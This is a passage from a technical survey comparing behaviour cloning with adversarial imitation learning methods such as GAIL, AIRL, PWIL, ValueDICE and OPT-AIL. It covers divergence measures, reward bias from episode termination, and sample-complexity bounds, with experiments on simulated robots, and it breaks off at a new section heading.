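Ghasemipour and colleagues and Ke and colleagues both place BC and AIL in one family. BC minimises the forward KL between the expert's and the learner's action choices, averaged over the expert's states. The standard chain rule for KL divergence shows what is missing:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d^{E}(s,a)\,\|\,d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(d^{E}(s)\,\|\,d^{\pi}(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{E}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{E}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\Big]$$

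The last term is behaviour cloning's objective, apart from a constant. Matching state-action distributions under forward KL adds the other term, which compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state.

BC still controls state visits indirectly. Ke and colleagues show that it also minimises the forward KL between whole episodes, because the transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel. If BC's average divergence per step is ε, the divergence over an episode of H steps is εH, and the divergence between state-action distributions can be no larger. The state visits therefore match when ε is zero, but in a long task εH can be large even if ε is small, and the learner may end up in quite different states from the expert.

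AIL differs from BC in that it compares the states the learner and expert visit, and usually uses a measure other than forward KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, which matches state visits using forward KL, to separate the effects of these differences. FAIRL should do about as badly as BC if the direction of the KL divergence explained AIL's advantage, and about as well as AIRL if matching state visits explained it.

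They used four simulated robots, including Hopper, with 4, 16 or 32 demonstrations and three training runs per setting. They kept only every twentieth state-action pair from each demonstration. These are the average returns with four demonstrations:

| Robot | BC | AIRL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant (four legs) | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
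| Walker (two legs) | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

With 32 demonstrations, BC was still far behind on all four, while AIRL and FAIRL came close to DAgger on most of them. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that matching the expert's state visits accounts for most of the advantage over BC. They reached no conclusion about mode-seeking, because each expert showed only one way of doing its task and so could not test it properly. They also found that, with enough tuning, either AIRL or FAIRL could outperform the other.

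The results make it unlikely that reverse KL is essential. But AIRL and FAIRL also practised in the environment, and BC did not, so the experiment cannot separate the benefits of matching state visits and of practice. The direction of FAIRL's reward in the small example also makes the experiment a doubtful test of forward KL. Thinning the demonstrations matters too. Kostrikov and colleagues note that BC is competitive with GAIL when BC gets full demonstrations.

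In a separate test, Ghasemipour and colleagues used a hand-drawn distribution of arm positions, with no demonstrations or reward, to train a simulated arm to push an object. The arm performed much worse than with reinforcement learning on the true reward, but the test shows that state visits alone can carry a good deal of information about a task.

Ke and colleagues found some advantage for reverse KL on simulated robots. It ended with higher returns than JS on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and similar returns on three others. However, both versions kept getting stuck, so the researchers mixed some of the true reward into training, which means the comparison doesn't test pure imitation.

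Xu and colleagues object that the state-visit hypothesis does not say which tasks it applies to, or why matching visits should produce a good policy. One answer comes from their tasks with permanent mistakes, where a wrong action shows up later as time spent in states the expert never visits. They also say that their good result is not due to total variation. Of two older methods, FEM measures the mismatch by its Euclidean length and GTAL by its largest single entry. Both, like GAIL, had already matched the expert on simulated robots from a single 1,000-step demonstration.

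We can check this by hand with the earlier two-step example, which had two demonstrations and a start state that appeared in neither. β was the probability of taking the expert's action in that state.

| β | Forward KL, step two | JS, step two | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.22 | Infinite at both steps |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.10 | Infinite at both steps |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Infinite at step one only |

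Under both forward KL and JS, the mismatch at step one is the same for every β, as it was under total variation. At step two, both measures are lowest when the learner always takes the expert's action. Reverse KL can't be used to choose β, because half of all episodes begin in a state with a recorded frequency of zero, which makes it infinite for every β. Other measures can therefore replace total variation here, but they must stay finite at undemonstrated states. In practice, AIRL's reward stays finite because a neural discriminator never outputs exactly 0 or 1.

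The opposite result does not depend on the measure either. On Xu and colleagues' tasks with isolated states, GAIL and the other methods did about as badly as the one that uses total variation. No measure of state visits can help if the learner's actions don't affect which states it visits.

Designers need not fix the measure in advance: *f-GAIL* (2020) learns one from the f-divergence family during training.

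### What a small mismatch guarantees

With rewards between 0 and 1, the imitation gap is at most H times the total variation distance between the average state-action distributions. If the KL divergence in either direction is ε, the total variation distance is at most √(ε/2), so the gap is at most H√(ε/2). *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves a bound of this kind for several f-divergences, including JS, using the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Its bound for AIL is linear in the effective horizon, while the corresponding bound for BC is quadratic.

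ε has a different meaning in each bound, so comparing the bounds does not show that AIL is better on long tasks. For BC, ε is the error in the actions at the expert's states. For AIL, it is the mismatch in state-action distributions, which already includes the consequences of earlier errors. Xu, Li and Yu say that their result does not make GAIL better than BC overall.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, obtain a similar split by classifying methods by the functions they match. GAIL and its relatives match rewards along the learner's own episodes. If the expert's and learner's average rewards differ by at most ε per step, the gap is at most of order εH. BC in effect matches values, the total rewards that follow an action, but only at the expert's states. A value can be as large as H, which adds another factor of H to the bound. DAgger matches the expert's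 values at the learner's states, which gives the earlier bound of order μεH.

Their analysis also shows that in some tasks where mistakes are final, an action error of κ lowers the return by on the order of κH², whichever method produced the policy. To keep its mismatch at a fixed ε as such a task gets longer, an AIL learner must reduce its action errors in proportion to 1/H. The linear bound does not guarantee that training will achieve this.

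### What the discriminator can tell apart

The exact measures assume a discriminator that can represent any function. With continuous states and finite samples, such a discriminator fails because it does not measure how far apart the samples are. Suppose the expert's recorded states all lie at position 0 on a line and the learner's all lie at 3. A perfect discriminator gives a total variation of 1 and a JS divergence of 0.69. If the learner's states move to 0.1, both values stay the same because the samples still do not overlap, while the Wasserstein distance falls from 3 to 0.1.

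A 1-Lipschitz discriminator must give similar scores to nearby states. If an undemonstrated state is 0.2 away from a demonstrated one, their scores can differ by at most 0.2. The learner therefore gets a usable reward near the demonstrations even when its own states never coincide with the expert's.

The same smoothness can mislead when distance does not reflect consequences. For Hopper, torso tilts of 0.19 and 0.21 radians are close together, but the episode continues at one and ends at the other. A smooth discriminator may score them almost alike. (Discriminators can also latch on to details that have nothing to do with the task, a problem that a later section covers.)

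AdRIL, one of Swamy and colleagues' algorithms, makes this spreading explicit with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. A pair's reward is its total similarity to the expert's pairs minus its total similarity to the learner's past pairs, averaged over episodes. If the kernel counts only identical pairs as similar, the reward is close to SQIL's fixed one. A broader kernel extends the credit to similar pairs. AdRIL did better than GAIL on all the simulated robots tested, and on HalfCheetah it needed far less expert data than BC.

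Xu, Li and Yu express the trade-off in a bound, simplified here:

$$J(\pi^{E})-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\|r\|_{\mathcal D}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{policy error}+\text{estimation error}+\text{optimisation error}\big)$$

The policy error is the smallest mismatch any available policy could achieve on the data. The estimation error comes from using finite samples, and it grows as the set of discriminators gets richer, because a richer set can fit chance patterns in the data. The factor $\|r\|_{\mathcal D}$ is the total weight needed to build the true reward from functions the discriminator can represent, and it shrinks as the set gets richer. If the discriminator can output only constants, the mismatch is always zero, however badly the learner behaves.

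They tested this on three simulated robots using a gradient penalty, a term added to the training loss that encourages the discriminator to be 1-Lipschitz. Penalty weights of 0.1 or 1 gave better results than no penalty or a weight of 10. Orsini and colleagues compared more of these techniques, known as regularisers. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input, did best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both common in supervised learning, were close behind and did about as well as the gradient penalty.

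Regularisers made little or no difference on the four easiest robots, which include Hopper. They mattered more on Humanoid, a simulated human body, and on tasks with a five-fingered hand. This suggests that results on Hopper are a poor guide to how much smoothness matters on harder problems.

### Wasserstein distance without a discriminator

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) avoids the second model by using the transport definition directly. It gives each expert pair a fixed capacity. As soon as the learner produces a pair, PWIL assigns its weight to the nearest expert pairs with capacity left, and the reward falls exponentially with the distance. The total distance under this greedy assignment may be larger than under the best one, so it is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. Assigning pairs greedily lets the learner get a reward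 at every step instead of only at the end of the episode.

Under simpler distance-based rewards, a learner can score well by staying near one demonstrated state. The limited capacity prevents this, because the learner soon uses up the capacity of the demonstrated states nearby, and its reward drops until it moves on. To do well, it has to visit the expert's states in roughly the same proportions as the expert did.

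Dadashi and colleagues compared PWIL with Kostrikov and colleagues' improved version of GAIL on six simulated robots, using ten training runs each. PWIL ended with higher returns on Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, about the same on Walker, and lower on Reacher, a simple arm. On Humanoid, PWIL scored over 7,000 from one thinned demonstration, while the improved GAIL did poorly even after an extensive search for good settings.

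PWIL's reward is always positive, which encourages a robot to avoid falling whatever the demonstrations contain. This may have helped on Humanoid, but it cannot explain the whole result. A robot that only stands scores about 5,000, while one that scores over 7,000 is running. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the discrepancy measure, because PWIL started training with the expert's state-action pairs in its replay buffer, each assigned the maximum reward.

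PWIL depends on a good definition of distance. For these robots, Dadashi and colleagues used straight-line distance after scaling each coordinate by how much it varied in the demonstrations. For a door-opening task with camera images, they had to learn the distance, because two images of almost the same situation can have very different pixels.

### Rewards that keep an episode going

The links between rewards and discrepancy measures hold only if all episodes have the same length. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the sign of the reward matters as much as its shape.

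GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive. If the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 everywhere, each step earns 0.693. A Hopper robot that stays upright for 1,000 steps collects 693, and one that falls after 100 steps collects 69, so the reward favours staying upright even without demonstrations. Another common choice, log D, is always negative. With the same discriminator, the upright robot gets −693 and the fallen one −69, so falling immediately gives the highest total reward.

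Kostrikov and colleagues ran this test with a positive reward on Hopper, using an untrained discriminator fixed at 0.5. The learner reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and higher than BC's in the same comparison. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the learner may end episodes early to avoid them.

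The same positive bias is harmful when the task is to finish quickly, as in the loop described earlier. Kostrikov and colleagues found this with a simulated arm that had to reach a block, where GAIL's reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations.

The correction for the loop adds an absorbing state, which the learner enters when an episode ends and never leaves. This state's indicator coordinate is 1 and all its other coordinates are 0. The discriminator learns a score for the state from both the expert's and the learner's episodes, and that score replaces the zero reward otherwise assigned automatically after an episode ends. If the reward in the absorbing state is r, the discounted total from then on is r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

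On Hopper, a good expert doesn't fall, so the absorbing state occurs only in the learner's data. Suppose the discriminator outputs D = 0.1 for that state and 0.5 for normal hopping. With reward log D and discount γ = 0.99, the absorbing state is worth about −230 and hopping forever about −69. The learner now has a reason to stay up, even though every reward is negative. In the arm task, the expert does reach the absorbing state, so the learner gets credit for finishing. With the correction, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

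Orsini and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale. In five of their ten tasks, episodes ended early after a failure such as a fall. Without the absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on these tasks, but adding the state removed that advantage. They concluded that much of the learning had come from the reward's bias rather than from imitation.

An AIL learner whose reward is always positive can learn to correct a dangerous lean simply because falling ends the episode and it collects no more reward. It does learn to recover, but from observing when episodes end, which BC cannot do, and it might learn the same skill with any demonstrations or none. Results on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid are therefore hard to interpret as evidence that AIL recovers well from mistakes, unless the experiment corrects for this effect. HalfCheetah's episodes all have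 the same length, so AIRL's and FAIRL's large lead over BC there must have another cause.

### Human demonstrations change the ranking

Orsini and colleagues compared rewards while randomly varying dozens of other settings, so their conclusions do not depend on one tuned configuration. They used 11 demonstrations per task and kept only every twentieth state-action pair. They scored each agent on its average performance throughout training, which favours agents that learn quickly, and compared the rewards by the 95th percentile of these scores.

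FAIRL did much worse than the others in their initial experiment, so they dropped it from the main one. Capping its rewards helped significantly, and they suspect that its exponential term produces extreme values. FAIRL's poor performance here does not match Ghasemipour and colleagues' good results with it, although those came from a few tuned settings instead of a wide random search.

With the absorbing state, AIRL's reward did best on every task where the demonstrator was a trained program, and log D was only slightly behind. With human demonstrations, GAIL's reward did best. Orsini and colleagues suggest this is because JS is bounded. The human operators decided when they had finished, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner may have been unable to match them exactly. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the learner visits a single state that the human never does,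 whereas JS adds only a limited penalty.

The explanation fits the small example at the start of this section, but the evidence comes from only two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. The human data also required smaller discriminators and stronger regularisation, and the learner did better when the discriminator did not use the expert's actions. Any of these differences could interact with the choice of reward.

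Simple preprocessing often mattered more than the choice of measure. Rescaling every input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 could improve or damage performance by much more than changing the reward function did, and the best form of rescaling varied by task.

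## How many demonstrations and how much interaction each method needs

Several theorems bound how many demonstrations and episodes of reward-free practice are enough to reach a given imitation gap. Comparing them shows what AIL gains from practice.

### The guarantees on one scale

Published bounds use different reward scales. Here ε is the permitted imitation gap as a share of the largest possible return, so ε = 0.01 allows a loss of one point in an episode worth 100. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors and uses these symbols:

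- S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the horizon.
- L is the logarithm of the number of candidates the learner considers: L_Π for policies, L_R for rewards, L_Q for value functions and L_P for transition rules. For infinite classes, such as neural networks, it counts how many members it takes to approximate all the others.
- σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return from episode to episode, with the largest possible return set to 1. σ² is the largest variance under any policy.
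- d measures how hard the environment is to explore. Roughly, it is how many times in a row a model can fit all earlier data and still be wrong about the next piece. The exact definition differs between OPT-AIL and MB-AIL.

| Method | Main assumptions | Demonstrations | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC, tabular | Deterministic expert | SH/ε | None |
| BC with log loss | Deterministic expert, in the policy class | L_Π/ε | None |
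| BC with log loss | Expert may randomise, in the policy class | σ_E² L_Π/ε² | None |
| MIMIC-MD | Tabular, deterministic expert, known transition rule | Smaller of S√H/ε and S/ε² | None |
| MB-TAIL | Tabular, deterministic expert | S√H/ε | HS²A/ε² |
| OPT-AIL | True reward in the reward class, rich enough value class | L_R/ε² | H²d(L_Q + L_R)/ε² |
| MB-AIL | True reward and true transition rule in their classes | L_R(σ_E²/ε² + 1/ε) | (dL_P + L_R)(σ²/ε² + 1/ε) + 1/ε² |

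The first row is a converted form of Rajaraman and colleagues' bound. The two log-loss rows give Foster and colleagues' results as restated in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. For OPT-AIL, L_R and L_Q count the candidates for a single step of the episode.

All the entries are upper bounds, so a method may need far less on a particular task. The conversion assumes that each step gives at most one point of reward. The theorems for MB-TAIL and OPT-AIL apply only to gaps of at most one point, which means ε ≤ 1/H. None of the rows covers GAIL as people usually run it, with neural networks and random exploration.

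### Two tabular methods

Rajaraman and colleagues designed MIMIC-MD (MD stands for minimum distance) for a learner that knows the transition rule. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies the expert's action at every state in the first half. In the remaining states, it chooses the actions that best match the frequencies of states and actions in the second half. It compares these frequencies only once an episode has reached a state missing from the first half.

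Copying prevents the failure in the drone example, where plain matching overrode a demonstrated action to reproduce an accident in the data. It also makes the estimate more accurate. Only a small share m of the expert's episodes, of order |S|H/N, ever leaves the states that the first half covers. Estimating from N samples how that share spreads over |S| states gives a total error of about √(m|S|/N), which is |S|√H/N. Over H steps this adds up to a gap of order

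$$\frac{|S|\,H^{3/2}}{N}$$

This improves on behaviour cloning's worst case by a factor of √H. The final matching problem can't be solved both exactly and efficiently in general, but an approximate solution adds only its own error to the gap.

MB-TAIL replaces the known transition rule with practice. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*, built it in three stages:

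1. Explore the environment, without using the demonstrations, until a learned model predicts the return of every policy under every reward accurately.
2. Clone the first half of the demonstrations and run the cloned policy. Keep the stretches that stay within the states the first half covers, and take the rest of the estimate from the second half, much as in replay estimation.
3. Match this estimate inside the learned model by alternately updating a reward and planning against it.

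The final gap is at most twice the error of the first stage, plus twice the error of the second, plus the optimisation error of the third. Exploration uses nearly all the interaction, about H|S||A| times as much as running the cloned policy. Since exploration doesn't depend on the demonstrations, one round could be used to imitate several experts in the same environment.

It takes many practice episodes to replace one demonstration. With 20 states, two actions, 100 steps and a permitted gap of one point, and ignoring constants and logarithms, BC's bound is 200,000 demonstrations. MB-TAIL's is 20,000 demonstrations and 800 million practice episodes, or about 4,400 practice episodes for each demonstration avoided. That much practice might be acceptable in a fast simulator, but it is infeasible on a physical robot.

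BC again benefits greatly from sharing one policy across all steps, which reduces L_Π to 20 log 2, or about 14, and the log-loss bound to about 1,400 demonstrations with no interaction. These figures are rough because the constants differ between theorems. MB-TAIL might also benefit from sharing one policy.

### OPT-AIL and MB-AIL

Tabular bounds are of little use for a robot with continuous states. *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPT-AIL, which works with general classes of functions, including neural networks. In each round, OPT-AIL chooses a reward that separates the expert from the learner's policies so far. It then fits a value function to the collected transitions under that reward, with a bonus for predicting a high return from the start. The bonus drives exploration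 because an overoptimistic prediction sends the learner to states where new data will correct it.

The reward updates use a "no-regret" algorithm, meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The practical version compares the expert with all the learner's stored experience. This gives a theoretical reason for using replay buffers, which Kostrikov and colleagues had already found useful. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) also analyses reusing old experience, for tabular tasks.

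OPT-AIL makes strong assumptions about the value class. The class has to contain the best value function for every candidate reward. It must also be "Bellman complete", meaning that if the learner takes any value function in the class and computes the values one step earlier, the result is also in the class. Adding more functions to a class can break this condition, so a larger network does not guarantee it.

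Xu, Zhang and colleagues report that OPT-AIL reduces the number of demonstrations by a factor of H compared with BC. Their comparison uses BC's worst case, in which the expert randomises and the policy class has a separate rule for each step. If the expert is instead deterministic, and each step's policy class and reward class have the same log-size ℓ, BC needs Hℓ/ε demonstrations and OPT-AIL needs ℓ/ε². OPT-AIL's theorem applies only when ε ≤ 1/H, and in that range BC needs no more demonstrations than OPT-AIL.

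MB-AIL learns a model of the environment instead of a value function. Li, Zhou and Zhang, who introduced it in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees*, assume that the transition rule and the reward are the same at every step. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and add the observed transitions to the data.
2. Compare the learner's total reward with the expert's average under each candidate reward, and update the reward with a no-regret algorithm to widen the expert's lead over the policies so far.
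3. Find the transition rule that makes the collected data most probable. Keep every other candidate whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of it.
4. Consider every combination of a policy and a remaining transition rule, and choose the one with the highest predicted return under the current reward.

The last step is optimistic, like OPT-AIL's bonus. Either the chosen transition rule is right and the policy does well under the current reward, or the next episode is likely to produce transitions that are evidence against the rule. After K rounds, MB-AIL returns a policy picked at random from the K it has tried. The exact algorithm would be impractical for large model classes, so the practical version trains several neural models and plans with them.

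### What each kind of data pays for

BC needs enough demonstrations to identify a policy, while MB-AIL needs only enough to identify a reward. Suppose, for example, that an expert is heading for one of 16 possible goals in a maze with one of 1,024 possible layouts. Episodes begin at random places, and the expert always reaches its goal by the shortest route.

A single demonstration reveals the goal. An AIL learner can then find the walls by walking into them, while a BC learner has to infer the layout from the routes the expert took. If each combination of goal and layout has one best policy, there are 16 × 1,024 candidate policies, so L_Π is about 9.7, while L_R is about 2.8. At ε = 0.05, the bounds are about 194 demonstrations for BC and 55 for MB-AIL. The variance σ_E² is zero here because, for each of the 16 candidate rewards, the expert's return is either always 1 or always 0.

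In general, when the expert is optimal and each combination of a reward and a transition rule has a single best policy,

$$L_\Pi \;\le\; L_R + L_P$$

With MB-AIL, the difficulty of learning the dynamics, L_P, increases the amount of interaction needed instead of the number of demonstrations. This reduces the number of demonstrations most when the environment is complicated and the expert's reward is simple. Li, Zhou and Zhang note that if there is only one candidate reward, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

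The opposite case is a simple policy in a complicated environment. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below a threshold chosen from 20 possible temperatures, in a house where the weather and visitors are unpredictable. BC can read the threshold off the recorded actions. To recover the same threshold, MB-AIL would have to model the house and estimate how often the expert's heating is on at each temperature.

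Randomness in the environment also favours BC when the expert is deterministic. The recorded action is exactly right in every state the expert reaches, so the randomness adds no noise to BC's action labels. AIL estimates averages over episodes, and an average of N noisy returns has a typical error of σ_E/√N. Getting this error below ε takes about σ_E²/ε² demonstrations.

By the bounds in the table, MB-AIL needs fewer demonstrations than BC with a deterministic expert when

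$$\frac{L_\Pi}{L_R} \;>\; 1+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\epsilon}$$

In the maze this ratio is 3.5, so at ε = 0.05 MB-AIL's bound is lower if σ_E² is below 0.125. If the floor were so slippery that the expert reached its goal only half the time, σ_E² would be 0.25. MB-AIL's bound would then rise to about 333 demonstrations, while BC's would stay at 194. For any fixed amount of noise, BC's bound is lower once ε is small enough. When the expert's policy is itself stochastic, both bounds include the σ_E²/ε² term, and which is lower depends mainly on the sizes of the two classes.

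MB-AIL needs fewer demonstrations and less interaction when the system is nearly deterministic. The terms in σ_E² and σ² disappear, and the number of demonstrations grows only as 1/ε. The amount of interaction still includes a 1/ε² term, but this comes from the algorithm that updates the reward, not from learning the environment.

Li, Zhou and Zhang interpret the extra demonstrations needed under noise as a fundamental difference between BC and AIL. But at least in tabular tasks, the need for them seems to come from relying on matching alone. MB-TAIL practises in a noisy environment and still needs only order 1/ε demonstrations, because it copies recorded actions wherever it can.

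Reward classes are not always smaller than policy classes, but in MB-AIL's experiments a small reward network was enough, while the policy network had to be larger. This result also shows that an AIL learner still has to represent a good policy, even if it needs few demonstrations to find one.

### What unlimited practice cannot replace

Practice alone does not show which outcomes are good, and this limits how far it can replace demonstrations. Suppose that one episode in N begins at a fork between two rooms. Neither room has a way out, and one of them, the expert's choice, gives a point at every step. The learner knows the building perfectly but not which room gives the points. All N demonstrations miss the fork with probability of about 0.37, and the learner then guesses wrong half the time. Its expected gap is therefore about

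$$0.37 \times 0.5 \times \frac{H}{N} \approx \frac{0.18\,H}{N}$$

On the common scale, this means that the number of demonstrations must grow as 1/ε, however much the learner practises without rewards. BC achieves the same rate when there are only two candidate policies, and Foster and colleagues' lower bound for deterministic experts also has this order. In general, practice can therefore reduce only the factor that multiplies 1/ε, such as the log-size of the policy class.

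Any lower bound that holds for a learner that knows the transition rule also holds for one with unlimited practice, because a learner that knows the rule can simulate as many practice episodes as it likes. Rajaraman and colleagues proved one such bound, a gap of order |S|H/N, which requires order |S|/ε demonstrations. Their larger bound of |S|H²/N does not cover unlimited practice because, as described earlier, it fails once the learner knows the transition rule.

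Li, Zhou and Zhang add bounds for noisy tasks. On a specially built family of problems, any learner needs at least order σ²/ε² demonstrations, with or without practice. It also needs practice episodes of at least order

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, L_P^2\, e^{-N}}{\epsilon^2}$$

They conclude that MB-AIL's use of practice is close to the best possible when demonstrations are few. The factor e^(−N) in the second bound limits this conclusion. If σ² is fixed and ε shrinks, the first bound requires N to grow as 1/ε², which makes the second bound negligible. The second bound is therefore informative only when a few demonstrations could be enough, and how much practice accurate imitation requires in noisy tasks remains largely open.

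### Matching without practice

One objection to AIL is that it beats BC only because it has more information. ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson introduced in 2020, is a natural test, because it tries to match distributions from demonstrations alone. It starts from the reverse KL divergence, written as a search for the best function x:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{E}) = \min_{x}\; \log \mathbb{E}_{d^{E}}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\big[x(s,a)\big]$$

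The second average seems to require practice, because it runs over the learner's own visits. ValueDICE avoids this by writing x as a difference between successive values of another function ν:

$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s',a')\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the learner's action there and γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, each later value of ν appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first term remains. The second average becomes (1 − γ) times the average of ν at the start, which the learner can estimate from recorded starting states. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that ν is the value function for the adversarial reward, so ValueDICE learns that value function directly.

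ValueDICE outperformed BC on simulated robots with a single demonstration and no practice. This appeared to conflict with the proof that no method restricted to demonstrations can do much better than BC in the worst case. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that ValueDICE's matching contributed very little to its advantage over BC.

The cancellation removes the learner's visits from the formula, leaving only averages over recorded states, so nothing in the objective guides the learner's actions elsewhere. For tabular tasks, Li and colleagues proved that BC's solution is one of the optimal solutions to ValueDICE's objective when γ is zero. They also showed that it is the only optimal solution for total variation matching from a single demonstration, with training limited to recorded states. They expect the same of other adversarial objectives but have not proved it.

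Li and colleagues' experiments support this. ValueDICE's code included a regulariser, but the BC baseline had none. When they added weight decay to BC, it also came close to the expert's return with only one demonstration. The original baseline also learned a stochastic policy whose mean and variance shared hidden layers, which they found hurt its performance considerably.

ValueDICE also failed on thinned demonstrations, where it did worse than GAIL, probably because ν links each state to the next and thinning breaks those links. Li and colleagues add that these robots have deterministic transitions and nearly identical starting positions, so one complete demonstration covers most of the states a good policy will reach. Results on such robots are therefore weak evidence of how a method behaves at states the expert never visited.

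Without practice, matching has no general advantage over BC. But giving BC the information that matching gets from practice would not close the gap between them. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that even a BC learner given the exact transition rule would still rate every policy that agrees with the recorded actions as equally good. To use information about the dynamics, a learner needs an objective that depends on where its actions lead, as matching does.

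The information can come from data that another policy collected earlier instead of from the learner's own practice. *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version of GAIL that has demonstrations and a fixed set of such additional data. Under linear assumptions about the reward and the transitions, the paper proves that this version uses the additional data about as efficiently as any method could. For a physical robot, old logs of clumsy behaviour could therefore replace some of the risky practice, provided they cover the states that matter.

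### When the learner can ask

A learner that can query the expert has more information than AIL has. BC and DAgger need a policy class that contains the expert's policy, but Viano and colleagues prove that with expert queries it is enough to represent the expert's value function, $Q^E$. This function gives the expected return from taking an action and then following the expert.

The proof starts from a standard identity:

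$$J(\pi^{E})-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim \pi}\Big[Q^{E}_h(s_h,a^{E})-Q^{E}_h(s_h,a)\Big]$$

Here $a^{E}$ is the expert's action and $a$ is the learner's, both at a state the learner has reached. The learner has no access to $Q^E$, but if $Q^E$ is among its candidates, it can close the gap by making the expert's lead in value small under every candidate.

The OVI algorithm builds a policy one step at a time. For each step, it runs the policies already learned for earlier steps and queries the expert at the states it reaches. It then alternates between finding the value function under which the expert most outscores the learner and shifting the learner towards actions with high values. This resembles the adversarial training of reward and policy in AIL, except that OVI compares the learner's actions with the expert's at states the learner reaches.

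A value function can be much simpler than a policy. An expert may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, or respond to details of a camera image that do not affect the return. BC has to learn this behaviour, which OVI can ignore. However, OVI has a weaker guarantee, with the number of queries growing as H⁵L_Q/ε⁴ on the common scale. For convex classes, the dependence on ε improves to 1/ε².

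Without queries, a learner may need many demonstrations even when the value class is small. Viano and colleagues prove that on some two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, any method restricted to demonstrations needs a number of them proportional to the number of states. Even infinite data may not help a broad class of methods that derive their policy from values alone.

Suppose the first move leads to room A or room B. In each room a correct second move earns one point, and the expert would make that move in either room. The two first moves are therefore equally good, but the expert always picks room A. The candidate value functions differ only in which second move is correct in room B.

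A learner that chooses by values alone must treat the two first moves alike, so it enters room B half the time. No demonstration covers room B, so in one of the two possible versions of the task the learner picks the wrong second move there at least half the time. Its gap is then at least 0.25 points, however many demonstrations it has. BC copies the expert's move to room A and loses nothing. AIL can also avoid this loss if its discriminator can tell the rooms apart, because the expert never visits room B. A single expert query in room B would show which second move is right there.

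Viano and colleagues also prove that a learner can need many episodes even when it knows the reward function exactly. In another family of two-step tasks, the learner does not know which first move leads to the rewarded state. The correct move differs between starting states, so the learner has to discover it separately for most of them. This requires a number of episodes proportional to the number of states divided by ε, even if the learner can query the expert in every episode.

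This is consistent with MB-AIL, even though the number of demonstrations MB-AIL needs depends only on the reward class. MB-AIL also assumes that the learner has a class of transition rules containing the true one, and the amount of practice it needs grows with the log-size of that class. In Viano and colleagues' family, the log-size is proportional to the number of states. With a single candidate reward, MB-AIL would need no demonstrations, but it would need at least as much practice as the lower bound requires. Under both results, learning the dynamics requires either practice or expert queries.

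### Learners that cannot represent the expert

Every guarantee in the table assumes realisability of some kind. Viano and colleagues list a learner's inability to represent the expert, alongside compounding error, as a common explanation for BC's failures, citing 2025 work by Rohatgi and colleagues and by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues. More demonstrations do not fix this inability.

AIL's objective is more forgiving in principle because it compares policies by what they achieve in the environment. If the learner can represent a policy that comes within 5% of the expert's return under every candidate reward, then an AIL learner that knew the expert's distribution and optimised exactly would also lose at most 5%. BC has no such guarantee, because the policy that best matches the expert's actions may still make a few disastrous mistakes. The faulty learner in the three-row corridor was an example.

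OPT-AIL and MB-AIL don't automatically have this advantage. OPT-AIL's value class has to contain the best value function for every candidate reward, and MB-AIL's policy class has to contain the optimal policy. A learner too limited to copy the expert may also fail these conditions.

Viano and colleagues tested learners of different sizes on four simple control tasks. The expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the learners had two hidden layers of 2 to 64 units each. BC had ten expert episodes, and DAgger and OVI had ten rounds of expert queries. With 64 units per layer, BC and DAgger performed well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the networks shrank, but OVI still performed well with two units per layer.

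DAgger's decline shows that practice and expert queries are not enough if the learner still tries to copy the expert's exact actions. The experiment did not include a method that practises without queries, as AIL does, so it does not show how well AIL would tolerate small networks compared with OVI.

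## Measured comparisons on long tasks

### The 2016 locomotion experiments

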